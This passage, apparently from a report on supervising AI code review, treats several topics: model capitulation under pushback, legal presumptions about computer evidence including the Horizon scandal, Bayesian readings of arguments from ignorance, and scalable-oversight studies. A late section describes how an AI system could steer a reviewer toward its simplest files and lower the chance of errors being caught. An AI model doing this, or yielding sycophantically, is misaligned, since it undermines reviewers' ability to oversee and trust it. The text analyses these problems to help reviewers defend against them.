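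These results don't show how often a model would yield in ordinary use. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as capitulating if it gave way in any of the five conversations, and they didn't report how often each model endorsed a falsehood rather than only suspending judgment. They say in one place that the conversations stop at the first capitulation and in another that they continue for all 20 turns. They also didn't test people in the same conversations. Few reviewers would argue with a system this way, and developers have since worked on the problem. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, released after these tests, describes training data aimed at reducing sycophancy when users push back.

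The tested models resisted a challenge only while they had a rebuttal. When they ran out of answers, none kept its claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, though that would often have been sensible. The argument "If your data is wrong, you are wrong" applies to everything a model has learned, so it is no more a reason to doubt the Earth's shape than to doubt any other fact. A reviewer who tells an AI system that it can't really know its code is safe makes the same kind of challenge. If the system then withdraws its claim, the reviewer has learned nothing new about the code.

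Probability makes this more precise. A retraction is evidence of a fault only if the system retracts more often when the change is faulty than when it is sound:

odds of a fault after a retraction = odds before × (retraction rate for faulty changes ÷ retraction rate for sound changes)

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a fault and asks, "Are you sure?" If the system retracts its claim 90 percent of the time whether or not the change is faulty, the ratio is 1, and after a retraction the chance of a fault is still 15 percent. But if it retracts its claim for 60 percent of faulty changes and only 5 percent of sound ones, the ratio is 12, and a retraction raises the chance of a fault to about 68 percent. If this second system stands by its claim, the chance of a fault falls to about 7 percent, which would meet the company's 90 percent threshold.

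Few companies know these rates, but they could estimate them by asking the system the same bare question about changes they already know to be sound or faulty, and counting the retractions in each group. The test has to use the reviewers' own wording, because a system that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may still retract it when a senior engineer says it is wrong.

A retraction that comes with a reason can be useful even if the system yields too easily. If the system says, "You're right, line 212 multiplies yen amounts by 100," the reviewer can read line 212. The line is evidence of a fault whatever made the system mention it. If the system says only, "You're right, I should have been more careful," the reviewer has the same evidence as before, including the passing tests. Reviewers can avoid many empty retractions by asking questions that the system can't answer properly just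 by agreeing, such as "Which tests pay an invoice in yen, and where do their expected amounts come from?"

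## Legal presumptions for and against computer output

Reviewers can't closely question every statement an AI system makes, so a company whose system has usually been right may want them to accept the system's statements until something looks wrong. English courts have treated computer output this way since 2000. Over the following years, they convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, based on records from a faulty accounting program.

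### What a presumption does

The classic account of presumption is in *Elements of Rhetoric*, a nineteenth-century textbook by Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop. He held that a view with a presumption in its favor stands until someone brings sufficient reason against it, but he denied that this makes the view probable. He compared the people who hold such a view to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to defend it but lose if they march out to fight in the open. A reviewer gives up the same kind of advantage by writing "the program miscalculates yen" when "conversion not shown" would have been enough, because the reviewer must then prove the miscalculation.

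Whately gave this protection to prevailing opinions and existing institutions, including the Church. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (Walton, 2008) surveys the criticism that followed. Some readers suspected Whately, an archbishop, of special pleading. A more serious complaint was that he offered no clear test of which presumptions are justified.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit later divided the reasoning into a fact, a rule and a conclusion. For example, a computer produced this record; courts presume that a computer producing a record was operating correctly; so the court presumes that this computer was. In her account, the conclusion leaves open whether the computer was in fact operating correctly.

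A presumption is therefore different from evidence. If an engineer inspects the computer and finds no fault, the record is more likely to be right, but the rule gives the court no information about that particular computer. If Parliament repealed the rule, every computer would be as reliable as before, though some trials would end differently. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes evidence as something facts give us, and a presumption as something we take because nothing counts against it.

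A presumption also differs from an assumption, which in the *Carneades* model needs support as soon as someone questions it. A question alone does not defeat a presumption. In the dialogue theory Walton proposed in 1992, a listener can simply refuse a proposition when the speaker first introduces it. If the listener does not refuse it, both sides are committed to it, and the listener then needs a good reason to remove it. Merely asking "What about currency conversion?" would not displace a company rule that a change counts as safe once it passes all the tests.

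A presumption is a rule that shifts a burden from one party to another. If it shifts only the burden of production, then once the challenger brings some evidence of a fault, the other side must again prove that the computer worked. If it also shifts the burden of persuasion, the challenger must prove that the computer was wrong.

### Three possible justifications

A presumption might be justified because it is usually true, because it saves trouble, or because one side can't get the evidence. Ullmann-Margalit held that a presumption is only as strong as its grounds in the case at hand, so we need to test whether each of these grounds holds for computers.

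The fact that most computers work properly most of the time is a weak reason to presume that the output in a court case is correct, because courts don't see a fair sample of computer output. Suppose an accounting program handles 100,000 monthly branch accounts and gets 99.9 percent of them right, but shows a shortfall that never happened in each of the other 100. Suppose also that someone really did take money from 200 of the accounts it got right. The program then reports 300 shortfalls, and a third of them are false. If prosecutors bring a case for each one, a court that relies on the program's 99.9 percent accuracy will greatly overestimate the chance that a given defendant's shortfall is real. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, since the rarer theft is, the larger the share of reported shortfalls that come from errors.

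Saving trouble is a reasonable justification for the presumption. A trial shouldn't have to stop for an expert to certify the phone that received a text message when, as in most cases, nobody doubts the phone. Once somebody does, the presumption saves less time because the court has to consider the point anyway. It also saves work for one party while another bears the consequences of a mistake.

If unequal access to the evidence justifies any presumption, it justifies one in favor of the person who doesn't have the computer's logs and error reports.

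### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had worked properly before an English court could admit a statement in a document it had produced. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Ministry of Justice, 2025) quotes the section. The party relying on the statement had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault was of a kind that couldn't have affected the document or its accuracy.

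In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. According to Mason's *Evidence from computers*, the Commission thought the section served "no useful purpose" and wanted to return to an older presumption about "mechanical instruments", which it took to include computers. Its reasons were largely practical, and it supposed that repeal would not burden defendants too heavily.

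The barrister Paul Marshall has called this a "colossal" error. As the Solicitors Journal summarizes his argument, the Commission relied on two false beliefs: that the operator can see most computer errors, and that most errors come from what the operator typed in. If those beliefs had been true, the presumption would have been fairly safe, because the operator would usually notice a fault and be able to describe it to a court. They are false for the kind of error in the payments example, where the program accepts a correct invoice for 5,000 yen and pays the wrong amount without showing an error.

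The Post Office had asked for the change. According to the Law Gazette, it told the Commission that it might need its computerized accounts to prosecute sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. It complained that such prosecutions could fail merely because the evidence didn't meet the section's "technical requirements". Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000. After that, according to *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023), defendants again had to show that a computer was not operating correctly.

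The table compares the two rules with a compromise that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords in March 2026. It shows how each would apply to a log from the company's testing tool, which records that every test passed.

| Rule | If nobody has evidence on whether the computer worked | The same rule applied to the test log |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The court doesn't admit the document. | The log counts for nothing until someone shows that the testing tool was working. |
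| The presumption, from 2000 | The court treats the computer as having worked. | The log counts until the reviewer finds some sign that the tool may have failed. |
| The 2026 proposal | The court admits the document unless there is a reasonable challenge. After one, it must be satisfied that the evidence is reliable. | The log counts until the reviewer has a reasonable challenge. The system must then show that the log is reliable. |

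The proposal keeps most of the convenience of the presumption, because undisputed output needs no proof. Its effect would depend largely on what a court accepts as a reasonable challenge. A defendant without logs could make one if it were enough to say, "I took nothing, and the branch accounts can't be right."

### How sub-postmasters lost their cases

Horizon, the accounting program that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, came into use in 1999. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters itself when the program showed a shortfall at their branches. From the account in the Solicitors Journal, a typical case went roughly like this:

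1. Horizon's records showed more money than the branch actually held.
2. The Post Office relied on those records in court. Because of the presumption, it didn't have to prove that Horizon was working.
3. The sub-postmaster said that the computer must be at fault. To displace the presumption, they needed evidence of a fault.
4. The faults were invisible from the branch. The Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs of this kind but didn't disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.
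5. With nothing to set against the records, the court accepted that the money was missing, and the sub-postmaster had no other explanation for the loss.

A court sent Seema Misra to prison for theft. She had blamed the computer for the shortfalls at her branch but couldn't identify the problem that caused them.

In theory, she had little to prove. According to the Ministry of Justice, the presumption no longer applies once someone shows that the software *may* not have been working correctly. Whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that the software did work. Self-defense in the murder trial divides the burdens in the same way, but a defendant who pleads self-defense was present at the killing and can testify about the knife, whereas sub-postmasters had not seen the faults happen. Even a burden that requires only a little evidence is impossible to meet when the other side holds all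 of it. Mason therefore describes the practical effect of the repeal as a reversal of the burden of proof.

It is harder to settle how much the presumption contributed to the miscarriages of justice. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a January 2025 press release, the Ministry of Justice attributed them to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. According to Boing Boing's blog post *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), nobody seems to have invoked the rule in the Horizon cases, though it may have influenced them anyway. Such influence is plausible because a presumption takes effect when the prosecution leaves out a witness, whether or not anyone mentions it.

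The ministry is right that non-disclosure caused the harm, but the presumption gave prosecutors an incentive not to disclose. Under section 69, a prosecutor who brought no evidence about Horizon's condition could not have used its records, whereas under the presumption the same silence helped the prosecutor win.

Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters, however. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust" until a group of sub-postmasters won a civil case in 2019, so it could presumably have found a witness to say so in a criminal court. In the 1990s, branches also used an earlier accounting program called Capture. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls for which its users were blamed. Patricia Owen,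 one of the people convicted in that period, pleaded not guilty to stealing £6,000 but was found guilty in 1998, while section 69 was still in force.

Owen died in 2003, and the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice has sent her case to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office is opposing appeals of this kind. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders) reports a May 2026 letter in which the Post Office's chairman wrote that it wasn't clear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. If he is right, we can learn little about section 69 from these convictions. Otherwise, they show that nobody looked closely at whether the computers had worked, even though section 69 required proof that they had.

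The Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 Horizon convictions between 2000 and 2015, and the Law Gazette reports more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. The lower figure probably leaves out cases that bodies other than the Post Office, such as the Crown Prosecution Service, brought on Horizon evidence. The Court of Appeal found 39 convictions unsafe in April 2021, as The Justice Gap reported. A government minister has said that over 100 appeals succeeded. Parliament then quashed the convictions in bulk through an act that became law on May 24, 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025).

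### The English rule in 2026

The act cleared the sub-postmasters but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, which closed on April 15. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and the data police extract from a phone.

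The line is sensible but hard to draw. The ministry put breathalyzer readings on the "recorded" side, although a breathalyzer calculates its result from a sensor signal and can calculate it wrongly. The ministry was worried about slowing down the courts, which hear a great many driving cases, and this is probably why it classified the readings that way.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, told the consultation that rebutting the presumption was "exceptionally difficult". According to Computer Weekly, BCS explained that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to get system logs, error reports and documentation, and that some lower courts lacked the expertise to examine software.

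Members of the House of Lords tried twice in early 2026 to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases. In March she offered the compromise in the table. She withdrew both amendments. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead.

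He also described a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. He added that their criminal courts had continued to function. This summary is second-hand, but it weakens the argument that courts can't function without the presumption. In September 2026, almost seventeen months after the consultation closed, the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

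### Presumptions for the person without the evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, addresses the same imbalance from the side of people who seek compensation for harm from a defective product. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

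Suppose a patient collapses after an insulin pump delivers far too much insulin. Under Article 10, the patient still has to prove that the pump was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. But the patient doesn't know how the software chose the dose, so Article 9 lets the court require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Hospital records of the collapse and the pump's dose display might be enough.

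The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to access and understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This would help when a manufacturer answers a request with 40,000 lines of logs. A manufacturer that shows a need for evidence can also ask for the patient's.

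Article 10 then provides for several presumptions.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. | A defect | The manufacturer withholds the dosing logs. |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. | A defect | The pump lacks a dose limit that the law requires. |
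| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances. | A defect | The pump empties its whole reservoir at once. |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. | That the defect caused the damage | The pump is known to overdose, and the patient's blood sugar collapsed. |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely. | A defect, a causal link, or both | A machine-learning model chose the dose, and the patient's expert can't trace how, but other patients had similar overdoses. |

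The presumption for an obvious malfunction rests on probability, because such a malfunction is good evidence of a defect regardless of who holds the logs. The presumption for withheld evidence exists because one party controls access to the evidence, and it also removes the advantage of staying silent. If a similar rule had applied to Horizon, a court would have presumed the program was faulty when the Post Office withheld records of the program's bugs.

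Technical complexity alone is not enough, because the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. That standard helps patients considerably in countries where judges must normally be close to certain, but it may help little where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The manufacturer could show that the pump delivered the dose the patient had entered, or that another drug caused the collapse. It could also argue that a presumption never applied, because it did disclose the logs or because an ordinary expert could follow them. The directive doesn't say how strong a rebuttal must be, so national courts will have to decide.

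Only individuals can claim this protection, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a supplier that the payments program underpaid would have to rely on its contract. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have adapted court procedure more widely to the problems of AI evidence, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports.

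### When a good record could support a presumption

The payments review differs from a trial in ways that affect how far these legal rules apply to it. Section 69 determined whether a court could consider a document at all, while the reviewer can read anything and give it little weight. The reviewer can also run the yen test again, whereas a court has to judge a past event that nobody can repeat. The directive concerns compensation after harm, which the reviewer is trying to prevent. A reviewer therefore needs presumptions mainly to save time, and has no reason to rely on one when checking would take only a few minutes.

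The content of the presumption has to change too. English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly, which is of little use with an AI system. A face recognition program can work exactly as designed and still match the wrong person. Researchers from the Probable Futures project told the Ministry of Justice that prosecutors should treat the errors of such probabilistic systems as important evidence for the defense. A language model can likewise run without a fault and make a false statement about the code. The company needs to know how often the system's statements of a given kind are true.

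A presumption would be reasonable for some kinds of statement, and the ministry's distinction between recorded and generated evidence is a good starting point. "All 212 tests passed", copied from the log of a separate testing tool, is close to a record. "The change is safe to release" is a judgment generated by the AI system, and a long series of accurate test reports is weak evidence that such judgments are good. The company should classify a statement by how it was produced rather than by its form. If the AI system can edit the log, or wrote the tool that produces it, the log should count as generated evidence.

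The system's record also has to cover the kind of claim at issue. Suppose engineers check 100 of the system's past statements about which functions its tests cover, and find that 97 were right. That seems enough for a presumption about test coverage. But if only five of the 100 concerned currency code, and two of those were wrong, the reviewer should not presume that the system is right about yen. The engineers must also have chosen the statements at random and checked them by a method that would have caught an error. Years without a complaint are a poor substitute for such a check, because users may not be able to see the errors, as happened with Horizon's bugs at the branch.

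The English test for cancelling the presumption is a good one if the challenger can get the evidence, because it requires only a sign that something *may* be wrong. In the payments review, a test file with no yen invoice could be enough, and the reviewer wouldn't have to find a payment that came out wrong. Bodlović's point that an explanation can be enough to reject a presumption based on plausibility also supports requiring little from the challenger here.

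Some events should cancel the presumption before anyone raises a doubt. If the company replaces the AI model or the testing tool, the old record is of a different system. A first contract in a new currency falls outside the cases the engineers checked. An error in one team's work should count against the presumption for every team that relies on the same kind of statement. Each sub-postmaster saw only one branch, while the Post Office was in a position to see them all. The company should therefore collect reports of the system's errors where any reviewer can read them.

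Canceling a presumption only means that the AI system must support its claim again. When the system withholds evidence, the company could go further and borrow from the directive. If the reviewer asks for the yen test log and the system doesn't produce it, the company could presume that the test never ran. The log may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a storage limit, but the system can easily rebut the presumption by rerunning the test.

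None of this should bind people outside the company. Suppose a supplier in Japan complains that it received 50 yen for an invoice of 5,000, but the company's records show full payment. The supplier can't open the program or read its logs. Baroness Kidron raised this problem in the March debate when she asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system", as Parallel Parliament records. The company has no good reason to presume its program is right until it has disclosed the payment record and checked it.

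The supplier has one advantage over a sub-postmaster, which is a bank statement showing 50 yen. But that statement is also computer output, so a presumption that computers operate correctly would favor both records equally. Somebody would still have to find out what the bank received.

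## When the lack of a disproof is evidence

Suppose the reviewer spends an hour reading the AI system's change to the payments program and finds no fault. The system then argues for approving the release by saying, "You have found nothing wrong with my answer." Logic textbooks call this an *argument from ignorance* and usually list it as a fallacy. Such an argument concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. The reviewer would be making the second kind by replying, "You haven't shown that the change is safe, so it isn't."

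Both forms can be good arguments. An hour of review that finds no fault is strong evidence that there is none if the reviewer would almost certainly have noticed one, but it is almost no evidence that the code handles yen correctly if the reviewer read only the part that handles dollars.

### From Locke to Walton

John Locke gave the argument its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in 1690, but he used the name for the tactic of requiring opponents "to admit what they allege as a Proof, or to assign a better". Hinton (2018) points out in *On Arguments from Ignorance* that this tactic has nothing to do with a lack of evidence. Locke was concerned with an unfair way of winning, in which one side leaves the other to do the proving. Hinton adds that the tactic may be fair when people have to choose a course of action, as in "Have you got a better plan?"

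Modern textbooks define the argument differently. Copi and Cohen, whom Hinton quotes, describe it as the claim that a proposition is true "simply on the basis that it has not been proved false". Such an argument can't be a deductive proof, because a proposition can be false even if no one has disproved it. But people who argue this way often want to show only that it is reasonable to accept the proposition until evidence against it appears.

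Walton contends in *Arguments from Ignorance* that the weaker argument is common and often legitimate. In one example, historians have searched tombstones and accounts of Roman military campaigns without finding a soldier who was decorated after his death. They can reasonably conclude that the Romans didn't give such awards, as long as they would drop the conclusion if a counterexample turned up.

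According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton thinks an argument from ignorance is reasonable when the burden of proof is on the right side. This doesn't seem to explain the Roman example. The historians' argument is good because an award to a dead soldier would probably have left a trace on a tombstone or in a chronicle, and the argument would be just as good whichever side had the burden of proof.

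### Belief and caution

Walton also counts a gun safety rule as an argument from ignorance: if you don't know that a gun is unloaded, assume it is loaded. Hinton objects that this is advice about how to act. People at a firing range can't see from a distance whether a gun is loaded, so their ignorance is not evidence that it is. They should conclude only that it might be loaded, and keep it pointed away from people. Similarly, it is prudent not to bet your entire fortune on black at roulette, but that is no reason to believe black will lose.

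A burden of proof works like the rule about guns, because the verdict "not shown" is a cautious default and doesn't make the code any more likely to be faulty. *Evidence of absence*, by contrast, affects what it is reasonable to believe. It comes from a search that found nothing but would probably have found something if it were there. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) make the related argument that law aims at practical decisions, while a critical discussion often aims only to make someone more or less confident, whether or not their confidence passes a threshold such as reasonable doubt.

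Walton illustrates the difference by comparing the missing person whom a court may presume dead with a hiker lost in cold mountains where many people have gone missing and none has survived for a week. Someone who vanishes from one city can live unnoticed in another, so years of silence are weak evidence of death. Walton treats the hiker's silence as evidence in its own right. It does add to the case for death, because a hiker who got out alive would almost certainly have contacted somebody, but most of that case comes from the mountains' survival record.

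### What a clean check is worth

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) use Bayes' theorem to distinguish good arguments of this kind from bad ones. The theorem gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, based on its probability beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or if it were false. On their account, the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

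For the payments review, the calculation needs two properties of the reviewer's check. The *detection rate*, *s*, is the probability that the check finds an error if there is one. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that it reports an error when there is none. A sound change therefore passes with probability 1 − *f*, and a faulty one with probability 1 − *s*. If the check finds nothing,

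odds that the change is sound = odds before the check × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*)

This follows from the equation that *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses for a drug trial that finds no toxic effects.

Suppose the reviewer starts out 80 percent confident that the change is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1, and never raises a false alarm. If the check catches only one error in ten, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 1/0.9 and raises the reviewer's confidence to about 82 percent. If it catches nine in ten, finding nothing raises the odds to 40 to 1, or about 98 percent. The table also includes a less confident reviewer.

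| Detection rate | Probability after a clean check, starting from 0.8 | Starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

For the reviewer who starts at 0.8 to reach the company's threshold of 0.9, the check must catch at least 56 percent of errors.

The standard textbook example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Hahn and Oaksford (2006) explain in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* why this argument is so weak. We already think ghosts are unlikely to exist, and we doubt that our tests would detect them if they did. An argument with the same structure can be convincing when these probabilities are different.

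False alarms weaken a clean result less when the check catches most errors. A check that catches 90 percent of errors but also flags 30 percent of sound changes still raises the probability that a change is sound from 0.8 to about 0.97 when it finds nothing, although a change it flags has only a 43 percent chance of being faulty. But if a check flags sound and faulty changes equally often, as a reviewer who objects to one change in five at random would, the lack of an objection is no evidence that a change is sound.

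This also affects whether finding an error is better evidence than finding none. Hahn and colleagues show that when a fault is as likely as not beforehand, finding an error is stronger evidence if the test is better at clearing sound cases than at catching faulty ones, provided the two rates add up to more than 1. Suppose a check catches 60 percent of errors and clears 90 percent of sound changes. Starting from even odds, a reported error makes a fault 86 percent likely, while a clean result makes the change only 69 percent likely to be sound.

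The order reverses when the reviewer starts out 80 percent confident that the change is sound. A clean result then makes the change 90 percent likely to be sound, while a reported error makes a fault only 60 percent likely. Hahn and colleagues measure an argument's strength by this final probability. That can be misleading, because the clean result multiplied the odds that the change is sound by only 2.25, while the reported error multiplied the odds of a fault by 6. Most of the 90 percent came from the confidence the reviewer already had. When an AI system says that the reviewer has found nothing wrong, the reviewer can fairly ask how much of the confidence in the change comes from the search.

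### Repeated checks

The reviewer might try to make up for a weak check by repeating it. If each check catches one error in ten, ten independent checks together have about a 65 percent chance of catching a given error. If all ten find nothing, the probability that the claim is correct rises from 0.8 to about 0.92, enough to pass the company's threshold.

But the checks have to be independent. Suppose every check catches the obvious errors, which are one in ten, and misses all the others. The first clean check raises the probability to 0.82, and the next nine leave it there. This could happen if ten engineers all assume that every currency has two decimal places, or if the company runs the same AI model ten times on the same code.

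Most cases probably lie in between. A reviewer might be able to recognize 30 percent of errors and have a one-in-three chance of noticing each of those on any reading. The detection rate for one reading is again 0.1. Ten clean readings raise the probability to about 0.85, and a thousand more would hardly change it, because the reviewer can't recognize the other 70 percent of errors. One yen test that an engineer on another team wrote from the bank's rules may be stronger evidence than all the rereading.

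### Whether people reason this way

Oaksford and Hahn also ran an experiment, which Hahn and colleagues summarize in their 2005 paper. Participants judged arguments on two topics, one of them whether a drug had side effects. Some arguments cited one study and others 50, and the strength of the listener's prior belief in the conclusion also varied. Participants found an argument more convincing when it cited more studies and when the listener's prior belief was stronger. They also found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones. The Bayesian account predicts all three effects.

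The difference between one study and 50 is hard to overlook, so Hahn and colleagues tested subtler differences. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on privatizing public transport, the dangers of cloning, environmental law and language acquisition. In each, one person argued for a conclusion, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other person should be. The source was either strong, such as a research body, or weak, such as passersby in a television street interview. The listener was either "fairly convinced" of the conclusion beforehand or only "sort of believed" it.

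| What the researchers varied | Mean rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | 5.58 (high) | 3.21 (low) |
| Type of argument | 4.53 (positive) | 4.27 (negative) |
| Listener's earlier belief | 4.47 (stronger) | 4.32 (weaker) |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the reliability of the source had a much larger effect than the other two. That is encouraging for reviewers, who need to ask how good a check was. The experiment is weaker evidence about failed searches, because in the negative version of the privatization dialogue, the speaker argued that privatization was *not* beneficial. This seems closer to evidence for a negative conclusion than to a search that found nothing.

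Their other experiment dealt with that more directly by looking at how complete a source of information is, which philosophers call *epistemic closure*. Suppose you ask whether your colleague Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organizer replies, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." This tells you almost nothing if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has answered, Smith must be coming. The inference gets stronger as more people reply.

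The researchers gave 72 undergraduates arguments about a library catalog, a train timetable, a hospital patient's notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Each participant saw one version of each. For the library, the versions with negative evidence were roughly:

- The catalog doesn't say that the book is off the shelf, so it is on the shelf.
- The catalog doesn't say that the book is on the shelf, so it is off the shelf.

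Like the argument about ghosts, the argument that the book is on the shelf infers that something is there because there is no evidence that it isn't. Participants rated it 6.16 on average, compared with 4.0 for the argument that the book is off the shelf. Across all four topics, arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36, so people found them fairly weak but far from worthless. On every topic, they rated both kinds of negative evidence below a source that plainly stated that the thing was there.

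*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extended the experiments to circular arguments and slippery slopes, and concluded that Bayesian accounts of reasoning can cover everyday argument more generally. These studies show that people's judgments move in the right direction, but not that they move far enough, or that people can estimate the detection rate of their own checks, as a reviewer must.

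If an AI system's report mentions no problem with yen, that is good evidence that none exists only if the tests would have revealed a problem and the report would have listed it. A system that reports only the tests it considers relevant is like a picnic organizer who has read only some of the replies.

Hahn and colleagues also dispute the common explanation that an argument from ignorance is a fallacy because it shifts the burden of proof. They argue that this explanation is circular. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe something, and someone who gives a good reason has met the burden, so we have to know that the argument is weak before we can accuse anyone of shifting it. They seem right about this, but probability alone doesn't make the burden unnecessary. If a clean check leaves the change 82 percent likely to be sound, the company still needs a rule for what to do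 at that probability.

### When the AI system chooses what the reviewer sees

When an AI system argues "You have found nothing wrong with my answer", the weight of that argument depends on how likely the reviewer was to find an error if there was one. That likelihood varies with the reviewer, the material they look at, and the time they have. An AI system that prepares the material can change the odds of finding an error without changing the code under review.

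Suppose the change affects 30 files, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors in any file they read. The system's summary directs them to ten of the files. If an error is equally likely to be in any of the 30, the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of reading the right file, and the detection rate is 0.3. Finding nothing then raises the probability that the change is sound from 0.8 to 0.85. But if the system picks the ten simplest files, where only one in 20 errors occurs, the detection rate is 0.045 and the probability rises only to about 0.81. A reviewer who assumes the check catches 90 percent of all errors will believe the probability is 0.98.

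The system doesn't have to intend any of this. Training that rewards approval could favor summaries that are pleasant to read and contain nothing to object to. The detection rate also falls if the system sends so much material that the reviewer has to skim, or explains a suspicious line so smoothly that the reviewer stops wondering about it. If the reviewer can't see the errors at all, as with the sub-postmasters who used Horizon, the detection rate is zero.

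A reviewer can guard against selection by choosing which files to open, either at random or by where a mistake would do the most harm. Opening ten random files keeps the detection rate at 0.3, which is low but known. The reviewer can also check one part thoroughly. Reading every line that handles yen may provide good evidence that yen conversion works, even if the reviewer has looked at little else.

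The company can measure detection rates by planting errors. Engineers could put 20 known conversion errors into old changes, mix these with sound changes, and count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound changes they flag. If they catch six of the 20, the estimate is 30 percent, although the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. Even at 54 percent, a clean check would raise a reviewer's confidence only from 0.8 to just under 0.9. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if reviewers know they are being tested, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The reviewers in the test should see the changes as the AI system would present them, with its summaries and explanations, or the company will measure the wrong rate.

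### How well people catch an AI model's errors

Research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, gives some reason to doubt that people's detection rates are high. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which participants knew that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

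One study recruited 192 people online and asked them questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. An AI model answered 75 percent of these correctly. Participants estimated the probability of each of the two possible answers before and after talking with the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which was meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Reading the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

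Overall accuracy can hide a very low detection rate. A participant who accepts everything this model says will be right 75 percent of the time and catch none of its errors. If each question has two possible answers, a participant who catches half of the model's errors but wrongly rejects one in six of its correct answers will also be right 75 percent of the time. When the first participant finds nothing wrong with an answer, it is still only 75 percent likely to be correct, compared with about 83 percent when the second finds nothing wrong. A company that wants to know how far to trust its reviewers' approval therefore has to measure their performance on right and wrong answers separately.

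In the other study, participants read long answers from the same model and could research them online. One group also got guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Some of that is to be expected, since anyone who looks for an error and doesn't find one should become a little more confident. But people who judged their detection rate correctly would not become more confident in wrong answers on average. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 wrong answers and initially considers each one 80 percent likely to be right. With a detection rate of 0.1 and no false alarms, the reviewer finds the error in ten of them, and confidence in those falls to zero. Confidence in the other 90 rises to about 82 percent, so the average across all 100 falls to about 73 percent. An average rise suggests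 that participants overestimated their chance of finding an error, perhaps because they mainly found pages that agreed with the model.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, though longer conversations may have been about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants succeeded partly through a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

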